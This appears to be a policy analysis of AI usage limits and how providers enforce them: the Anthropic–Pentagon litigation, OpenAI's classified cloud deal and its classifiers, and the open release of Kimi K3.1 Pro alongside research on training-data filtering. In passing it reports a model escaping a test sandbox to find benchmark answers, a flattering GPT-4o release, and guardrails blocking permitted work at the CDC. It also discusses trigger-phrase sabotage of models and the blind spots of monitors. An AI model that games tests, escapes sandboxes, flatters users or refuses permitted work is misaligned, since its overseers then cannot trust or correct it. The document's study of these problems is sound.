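The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government was telling Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that it feared Anthropic would deliver a "poisoned" model.

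Lin treated these changes and the Pentagon's behaviour as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The Pentagon had also decided to keep using Claude for up to six months.

Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. The argument is persuasive that the company did not intend sabotage in February 2026, but its intentions could change later.

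### Limits that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic's lack of access helps rebut the sabotage charge, but it also undermines the two limits. If an analyst had given Claude the phone records of a million Americans, Anthropic would not have seen the request, and it could not have turned the model off even if it had read about the programme in a newspaper a month later. Anthropic's lawyers stressed this weakness because it helped their case. They told the D.C. Circuit that the company could not enforce its usage policy in the Pentagon's operations and could influence its models only before the Pentagon deployed them.

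Anthropic could try to train the limits into the model, since training is the one safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. But the model would have to recognise a prohibited use from the text it receives. A request to match 50 names with addresses might come from an investigation of one terrorist cell or from a program working through a whole city in batches of 50. Claude could also rank a list of targets with no way to tell whether an officer would review the list or a drone would act on it. Training can prevent some flagrant abuses, but it can't reliably enforce a rule about what happens outside the conversation.

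The contract still gave Anthropic some protection. Pentagon lawyers might have advised against breaking it, and Anthropic could have sued or refused to supply the next model. But it could have done either only after learning of the breach, most likely from a leak or by asking someone.

An Anthropic executive once asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, and the government held it against the company. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and nobody identified any attempt to interfere with it. Even so, Michael cited the question as a reason for distrust. At a 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's lawyer argued that no company executive should be questioning how and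 why the military uses its technology (Parloff, 2026). A provider that has no logs and may not ask questions has to rely on the customer's account of how its model is used.

Michael had a better reason to object to another of Anthropic's ideas. By his account, the company suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack can hardly wait for a company's permission. But the veto would have been only contractual, because Claude would have kept working whatever Anthropic said. Anthropic says it later offered contract language that disclaimed any veto over operations.

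Only the Pentagon could have enforced the limits by technical means. In its brief, Anthropic suggested "operational controls tied to specific uses" as a milder way to address the government's fear of a veto. Such controls could also enforce the two limits. For example, the Pentagon could configure its targeting software to send Claude's suggestions to an officer's screen and never directly to a weapon. It could also have an independent inspector review the risk scores. Anthropic would still have to trust that these controls were in place.

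### The strike on a school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The military was still in the phase-out period and was choosing targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

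The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei added that a human makes the final decision. Anthropic had no prompts, outputs or risk scores to check. Although a chief executive might have legal or political reasons to profess ignorance, Amodei's claim not to know fits what both sides accept about the technology.

Amodei's statement therefore doesn't establish whether Claude played a part. The model might have summarised an out-of-date report on the building, ranked the building among other targets, or not been involved at all. Records held by the military or Palantir might show which. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.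 Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

If a person did approve the strike, it probably broke neither of Anthropic's limits. Perfect enforcement of those limits would have stopped an autonomous weapon, but not an officer who relied too much on a bad recommendation. A monitor that scores prompts for harm might not have helped either, because a question about what a building is used for looks harmless, and helping to choose military targets was the system's purpose.

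The lack of records also makes it harder to prevent the same problem from happening again. After the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic studied its logs and improved its classifiers. If Claude made a mistake that contributed to the deaths in Minab, the company can't correct it in the next model unless the military explains what went wrong.

### A static model and its successor

The D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's other case on 19 May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, Judge Gregory Katsas told the company's lawyer that it didn't really matter whether the court considered the current model or the one the military would need in three months, because "AI three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today". He said the Pentagon would face an unpredictable model even without a remote switch. Judge Neomi Rao called it "a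 fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Katsas was right that we can learn little from a static model about its successor. Anthropic trains each new model outside the Pentagon's control and could train it to refuse work that the old one did. The government's lawyer made a similar argument to Lin in July. He said that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check how the manufacturer built it but can't do this with a model, and that each new version is another opportunity to add an undisclosed guardrail. He cited the refusals at the CDC as an example of a guardrail that had blocked permitted work.

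Testing is the main protection against this, and how well it works depends on what the developer has hidden. If the next Claude refused to help plan air strikes, testers would find out as soon as they asked. Broad refusals based on a company's moral views are therefore fairly easy to catch, because they affect the tasks the military wants done.

Rare refusals are harder to find. Suppose testers try 10,000 realistic prompts and get no unexpected refusals. If real use resembles the tests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. On a network that handles 100,000 prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 30 unexpected refusals a day.

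Deliberate poisoning would be harder still to detect. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase, then give subtly wrong answers. Testers who didn't know the phrase would be very unlikely to find it by chance. The Pentagon's tests therefore protect reasonably well against the guardrails its lawyer described, but much less well against a skilled saboteur.

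This shows that Anthropic would have an opportunity to sabotage a future model, but not that it wants to. Lin noted that many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update, and found no specific reason to suspect Anthropic of planning to. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have the same opportunity, so changing suppliers reduces the risk only if the Pentagon has better grounds to trust the new one.

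It also isn't clear how accepting "all lawful uses" would have helped, since signing the clause would not have made the next model easier to inspect. In March the government told Lin that it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the clause. Later it argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If secret changes were the real worry, the clause could not have removed it.

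Static models do give the Pentagon one important protection against bad updates, because new versions aren't installed automatically. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT users received it whether they wanted it or not. The Pentagon could reject a new version of Claude that seemed suspicious and keep the one it had already tested. Doing this for long would leave it behind, a serious disadvantage when models improve so quickly, but the model it was using would not suddenly fail in the middle of an operation.

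Katsas's point also implies that Anthropic kept some influence. It had no control over a model it had delivered, but a customer that wants the latest capabilities has to return for each new model. Each time, Anthropic could decide what to train into the model and whether to supply it. This is probably the strongest safeguard left to a provider without access to the customer's network, though it is slow and doesn't affect models already in use.

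### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms fell far short of that. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

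On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever its reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work the Pentagon considered authorised.

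The two courts could reach different results on the designations because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the law before her. The courts did disagree about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit's majority attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute and found no causal link to Anthropic's public advocacy.

The majority treated trained refusals as grounds for excluding the supplier, even though they are the only safeguard in the table above that keeps working after delivery. A remote switch might be no safer legally. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading could also cover a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills, or one that can send out updates. A provider that guards against misuse of its model could therefore risk exclusion with or without access to the customer's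 network.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

Both disputes may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it because the court had reversed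 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Both sides had already agreed to pause an appeal against her earlier, temporary order until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

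## OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but announced much the same limits on use. OpenAI said it could enforce these limits because it would keep running its own safeguards around the model, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

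### The terms OpenAI has published

In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company names three prohibited uses and quotes some of the contract. The quoted clauses are narrower than the limits:

| OpenAI's stated limit | What the published clauses prohibit |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
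| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions for which the same rules require human approval |

The difference matters most for weapons, because the clause applies only where another rule requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve every shot. US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war.

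OpenAI relies on several measures to enforce the limits. Its models run only in the cloud, and it does not install them on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers that it runs and updates. It does not supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

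The clauses on surveillance changed within days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered" about legal ways to use AI for surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional clauses, though Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had not formally signed them yet. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither published clause mentions this exclusion, so it isn't clear whether the contract contains it.

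OpenAI says that changes in the law can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the clause on autonomous weapons refers to whatever law, regulation or policy requires, without a date. An unpublished clause may settle the matter.

### What remains secret

OpenAI has not released the full contract. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security work, told one critic that she was not obliged to share the wording, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Poulson explains that agreements of this type are also exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website.

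The Intercept sued for records of the Pentagon's deals with four AI companies and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February with a section titled "System Oversight", which the government had blacked out entirely. The section might explain how OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use, or it might concern only the Pentagon's own supervision of the system.

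Another document called for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer confirmed this as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI says it was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final contract doesn't include it. A separate document shows that both sides signed a version with the same number on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. The released documents don't show which text the two sides signed.

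Even OpenAI's account shows that the Pentagon had at some point asked for fewer refusals. This is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's defence of the deal, in which she wrote that the "Department was not asking us to modify how our models behave" (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). She may have meant only the final negotiations.

### Why a classifier may not recognise surveillance

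OpenAI claims that its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. To do that, it would need to see how the Pentagon uses the model and tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. OpenAI has not said whether its staff can read prompts or classifier alerts on the classified network. Even if they could read everything, they might not recognise a violation.

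Suppose an intelligence office has a large table of phone locations, some from a foreign telephone network and others from a commercial broker that buys data from phone apps. An analyst gives the model the device numbers of 40 phones belonging to suspected arms smugglers overseas and asks which phones were often in the same place at the same time. A second analyst asks the same question about the phones of 40 people who organised a protest in Ohio. The two prompts differ only in the device numbers, but the first request is ordinary foreign intelligence work and the second seems to be the kind of tracking that the March clauses prohibit.

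A classifier with access to the coordinates might detect that the second group was in Ohio. However, the office's software could replace coordinates with codes before the model received them. A location in Ohio also would not prove a violation, since the person there could be a visiting foreign spy. To identify a violation, the classifier would need information about where each record came from, whom it described and why the analyst was asking.

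A better classifier would not solve this. Under Bayes' rule, a prompt is evidence of a violation only if a forbidden project is more likely than a lawful one to produce it. If both are equally likely to produce it, the prompt leaves the odds of a violation unchanged, and so do a hundred prompts like it. Weak signals, by contrast, each shift the odds slightly and can add up when a monitor links enough of them.

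Few real cases would match so clearly. A classifier could catch a prompt that named an American activist and asked for a list of everyone she had met. A monitor that linked requests could also notice an office running the same search on thousands of people, though the military also analyses large foreign datasets. The Pentagon could make violations easier to detect by labelling each dataset with its source and legal authority, and each request with its purpose. OpenAI's classifiers could then check the labels. But OpenAI would have to trust the Pentagon to label the datasets and requests honestly, so the verification would no longer be independent.

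### Laperruque's objections to the surveillance clauses

Even if OpenAI had the right facts, it would still have to know what the contract forbids. Laperruque (2026) finds the wording unclear in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. Laperruque works on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, but wrote the article in a personal capacity.

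He objects first to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the March clauses. US agencies often describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental, meaning that they expected to receive it but were looking for something else. For example, US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" surveillance.

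The clauses also leave open whether surveillance includes searching data the government already holds. In defending its warrantless surveillance programmes, the government has long maintained that only the initial targeting and collection count as surveillance. On that view, Tuesday's request about the protesters would not be surveillance, because the office had already bought the records. The March wording prohibits tracking through the "use" of purchased data, which Laperruque considers encouraging. But the published text doesn't define tracking or monitoring, so a Pentagon lawyer could still argue that building a profile from old records is neither.

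Laperruque's third concern is that excluded agencies could have permitted users submit requests on their behalf. An NSA analyst on a joint task force might give a list of names to an army colleague who has access to OpenAI's model. OpenAI's system would then record a request from a permitted user. Laperruque considers the exclusion meaningful, but asks how OpenAI would enforce it in such cases and whether the company intends to keep it. Mulligan has said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

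OpenAI says the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the models for it. Mulligan told a critic that the Pentagon had no legal authority to acquire or analyse commercially available data on a large scale. The Intercept countered by citing a declassified intelligence report and the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data, which the agency's lawyers had approved. OpenAI's reliance on existing law is less reassuring if Mulligan, its own negotiator, misjudged what the Pentagon believes the law allows.

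### Weapons and the selection of targets

Cloud-only deployment has a clearer benefit in restricting autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that its contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would have to run the model on the device itself. The argument is good for a drone that has to keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data centre. Cloud-only deployment makes this harder, and OpenAI's classifiers might detect it, but it remains possible.

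The model could also influence an attack much earlier. Suppose it analyzes surveillance images and ranks 30 buildings as possible weapons stores. An officer approves the first five, and aircraft strike them with ordinary guided missiles. The attack is compatible with cloud-only deployment because the model never runs on a weapon. It may also comply with the contract, since a person made the final decision. An unnamed source told The Verge, in remarks relayed by Glover, that large systems in the cloud already do much of the identifying and tracking of targets.

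How much that person's decision counts depends on how carefully they check the ranking. Laperruque warns that human review can exist in name only, citing reports that Israeli personnel spent less than a minute reviewing each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. A classifier would process the list of buildings but would have no record of how long the officer spent checking them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out that responsibility can be assigned after a weapon fires, whereas Anthropic had asked for human oversight beforehand.

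### What classifiers, engineers and termination could add

Each of OpenAI's safeguards could help with a different part of the problem, provided that the company got the necessary information:

| Safeguard | What it could add | What OpenAI would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Block or flag openly prohibited requests, and adapt to new ones | The source of the data, the purpose of the request and what happens to the answer |
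| Cleared engineers | Ask about a project and notice uses that the prompts don't reveal | Which projects exist, who requested the work and how people use the results |
| Termination | End the supply of models and give the Pentagon a reason to comply | That a violation occurred, with enough evidence to defend the decision |

The engineers are probably best placed to learn why someone is making a request. Under the February amendment, they can work alongside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer sitting near Tuesday's analyst might ask whose phones those were.

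But the amendment describes the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system, which is different from auditing them. The engineers also depend on the Pentagon for access to its projects. They can't supervise much of the work, since the department employs nearly 800,000 civilians and more than 2 million service members. Warren quoted Pentagon figures that more than 1.3 million employees had generated tens of millions of AI prompts in five months. These figures don't describe OpenAI's classified service, but even 20 million prompts over that period would be more than 130,000 a day.

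An engineer who found a violation might also struggle to report it. Secrecy rules could prevent them from describing a classified project to OpenAI executives who lack the right clearance. Altman also reportedly told employees that Hegseth had ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that even a one-star general might have difficulty raising such a problem without the defence secretary intervening.

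Terminating the contract would be drastic, and OpenAI could justify it only after discovering a violation. OpenAI would also have to consider what happened to Anthropic. It hasn't said whether it could immediately switch off the model on the classified network or would have to rely on the Pentagon to stop using it.

OpenAI's control over live classifiers is closer to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic than anything Anthropic could do. If OpenAI can block a request, it can in principle block one in the middle of an operation. Mulligan says the Pentagon accepted this because it objected to a company governing military decisions through usage policies but didn't mind if the model refused requests. That may have been true in February, but the D.C. Circuit has since accepted trained refusals as grounds for excluding a supplier. A provider that used its safeguards forcefully could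 be excluded too.

### Amodei's charge of "safety theater"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, harshly criticized the agreement in an internal memo that The Information published. The memo dates from 27 February, three days before OpenAI published the additional clauses. According to the order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's case, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" with the Pentagon "safety theater". He also wrote that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying was "just straight up lies". The order doesn't repeat any technical reasons he may have given.

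OpenAI has publicly defended its agreement by saying that it has more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's, and that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies. Mulligan added that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses. The court's findings about Claude Gov support part of this comparison because, if OpenAI's safeguards work as described, OpenAI would have much more control than Anthropic had.

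The classifiers can block a blatant request, so calling them "theater" seems too harsh. But "independently verify" is an overstatement, because OpenAI would need the Pentagon to tell it where the data came from and how officers used the results.

### No public record of a detection or refusal

Nothing public shows OpenAI's safeguards detecting a violation or refusing a prohibited request on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI restated its limits in July, when it published principles for national security work. In September a spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross those limits, but gave no example. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the limits but gave no evidence of how OpenAI had enforced them.

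This silence is weak evidence either way. The Pentagon may never have made a prohibited request, the classifiers may have blocked some without anyone announcing it, or violations may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI could reveal more without exposing military secrets. For example, it could let a cleared outside auditor submit mock surveillance requests mixed with lawful ones, then publish the share of surveillance requests that its classifiers caught.

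### Other companies' classified agreements

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Warren complained that Congress had learned little about the terms except that they permitted "lawful operational use". She asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were the same and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

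More is known about Google's terms, mainly through reporting by The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discretion over its safeguards, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause that gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

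According to PYMNTS, Google's wording on weapons covers "target selection", which OpenAI's published clauses don't mention. But it says only that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" such purposes without appropriate human oversight. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If these reports are accurate, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen a filter that got in its way, while OpenAI could refuse such a request.

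The Google and xAI papers that The Intercept obtained contain no section on system oversight. The companies' classified contracts might contain one, but as of September the government had not released them to The Intercept.

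## Kimi K3.1 Pro: safeguards in a model anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the platform Hugging Face on 4 November 2026, so anyone can run and alter a copy. OpenAI, by contrast, kept its Pentagon models in the cloud so that it could continue to run classifiers around them.

If a criminal downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on his own machines, his prompts never reach Moonshot, so the company has no logs to search and no prompts for its classifiers to score. It can't ban him, because he has no account. If it fixes a dangerous fault in a new version, he can keep the old one. Nobody can recall an open model after people have downloaded it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anthropic had little more control over Claude on classified networks, but it at least knew its customer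 and could refuse to supply the next model.

The remaining safeguards come from the model's training. A developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or leave dangerous material out of the training data. Refusals are fragile in an open model because anyone with the weights can train it further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that earlier methods of making safeguards withstand such retraining consistently failed within several hundred training steps.

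### The same model on Moonshot's servers

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It has a provider's usual controls over the apps and API, and before it published the weights it could also have withdrawn the model from everyone. Now a user who loses an account can use a copy of the model elsewhere.

Hosting a model makes monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee that the safeguards work. In July, before the weights of K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, were public, two government bodies tested its hacking skills: the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The news site Forkast reports that K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting attacks and that it helped develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) "without pushback". The results were preliminary and came from simulations,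 and K3.1 Pro may behave differently.

Few people can run K3.1 Pro themselves. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Many users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can monitor them much as Moonshot can. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that companies that sell access to the model and take in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require monitoring. But a state hacking group can afford its own machines, so hardware costs mainly hold back less dangerous attackers.

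### What Moonshot left out

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, the training done after a model first learns from huge amounts of text. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the post's cybersecurity section. Moonshot had noticed that hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up post-training. It traced the rise to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between initial and final training, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning.

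For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. K3.1 Pro inherits K3's initial training, which the filtering apparently didn't cover.

Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, xdev-bench-hard. For each task, the model receives the source code and compiled program for software such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It then has three attempts to write an exploit that can run arbitrary code with the software's usual defences switched on.

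| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, which is very unlikely unless the test has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much through luck. If it has 42, the difference is still only four tasks. The gap between K3 and its successor is far too large to be luck.

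Comparing versions of one model with and without the filtering is the right way to isolate the filtering's effect, and few developers publish such a comparison. The result is weak evidence that the filtering reduced hacking skill, but good evidence that any reduction was small. Even if the 9.5-point drop is real, it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

The scores also don't estimate how often a real attack would succeed. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but produced no full exploits in the two governments' tests, where leading US models produced them in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot's tasks point the model to a known flaw, but an attacker may have to find one first.

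### Which models to compare it with

Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with the strongest models available. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

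Two other hacking tests in ITHome's table of results support the claim that K3.1 Pro trails closed models. On ExploitBench, it scored 74.7, while Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 83 to 100. On ExploitGym, it scored 20.7, while they scored 30.4 to 42.4. The table has no closed-model scores for xdev-bench-hard.

But a closed model's provider can watch for attackers and ban them, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign. An attacker might prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody monitors. Moonshot's rule also allows more hacking skill in an open model each time closed models advance.

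Thinking Machines, another AI company, used a different comparison for its own Inkling models. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it mainly considered whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. By this standard, releasing K3.1 Pro looks easier to defend, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher on Moonshot's test. Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, though perhaps by only one task.

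### How well filtering resists retraining

Moonshot's scores measure the model as published, not how hard it would be to train the missing knowledge back in. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this for biology.

They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched the data for listed terms such as "pathogen". One version of the filter removed every document with at least two such terms, which made up 8.42% of the main training data. A milder version, used in the final stage of training, passed these documents to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

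The researchers then gave the models WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing would score 25%, and they had trained the unfiltered model until it reached about 50%. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on this material and equally well on unrelated subjects.

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. This is strong evidence that filtering can work better than added safeguards, at least for small models and factual knowledge.

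The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool retrieved. For example, a model that has never learned how a virus spreads can answer questions about it after reading a paper on the subject. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence in the study held up when someone both retrained the model and gave it documents containing the information.

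This weakness matters for K3.1 Pro, which accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. It may also help explain the small drop on xdev-bench-hard. The model receives the source code and a hint with each task, so it relies less on facts that the filtering might have removed.

### A follow-up in 2026

A later experiment suggests that filtering delays a capability, and that a model needs less data to catch up as its general ability improves. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld training on particular skills in chess, the board game Othello, chemical notation and ordinary text. Their largest models had 7 billion parameters.

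In one experiment, researchers trained chess models only on games in which nobody gave check, then had them rank the legal replies to a check. The models' first choice matched the human player's move in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training. They had learned nearly all of this skill from games without checks. But they were much worse at recognising which replies were legal, so the filter had still removed some ability.

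Hacking may be similar, because the skills a programmer uses to trace a fault also help an attacker exploit it, and Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding tasks. A developer can filter out facts about pathogens without affecting the rest of a model's abilities, but probably could not remove most hacking skill without making the model a worse programmer.

Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model with the same general ability. When they restored the missing documents, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

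These results are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who used 300 million tokens, equal to only about 0.055% of the original training data. Marosi and Antal continued training their Rust model on up to 13%. Filtering may therefore stop someone with a small budget but fail against someone who can afford much more training.

In chess and ordinary text, the data needed to restore a skill fell about tenfold for each fixed step in the model's general progress. This trend is worrying for K3.1 Pro, which is 400 times larger than any model in the study. If it also holds for hacking skills at that size, restoring them could take comparatively little data, though each training update would require far more computing power.

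Filtering the training data still worked better than removing a skill afterwards. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn them as models that had learned the skill and then had it removed.

### The case for open weights

Some legitimate customers, like criminals, want to use a model independently of its provider. A hospital can run K3.1 Pro on its own machines without sending patient records to Moonshot or accepting a provider's retention rule. This may matter more with Moonshot than with some other companies, because Forkast reports that a breach at Moonshot in April 2026 exposed data across users and that the company never publicly addressed it.

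A customer with its own copy can also keep one version unchanged for as long as it likes, which pinning a version on a provider's service doesn't guarantee. But the hospital's staff would have to install any fixes themselves and watch for bad behaviour. Constantin mentions that in August K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, so this could be demanding.

Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Defenders may have to give a model real attack code, and a commercial classifier could easily mistake this for an attack.

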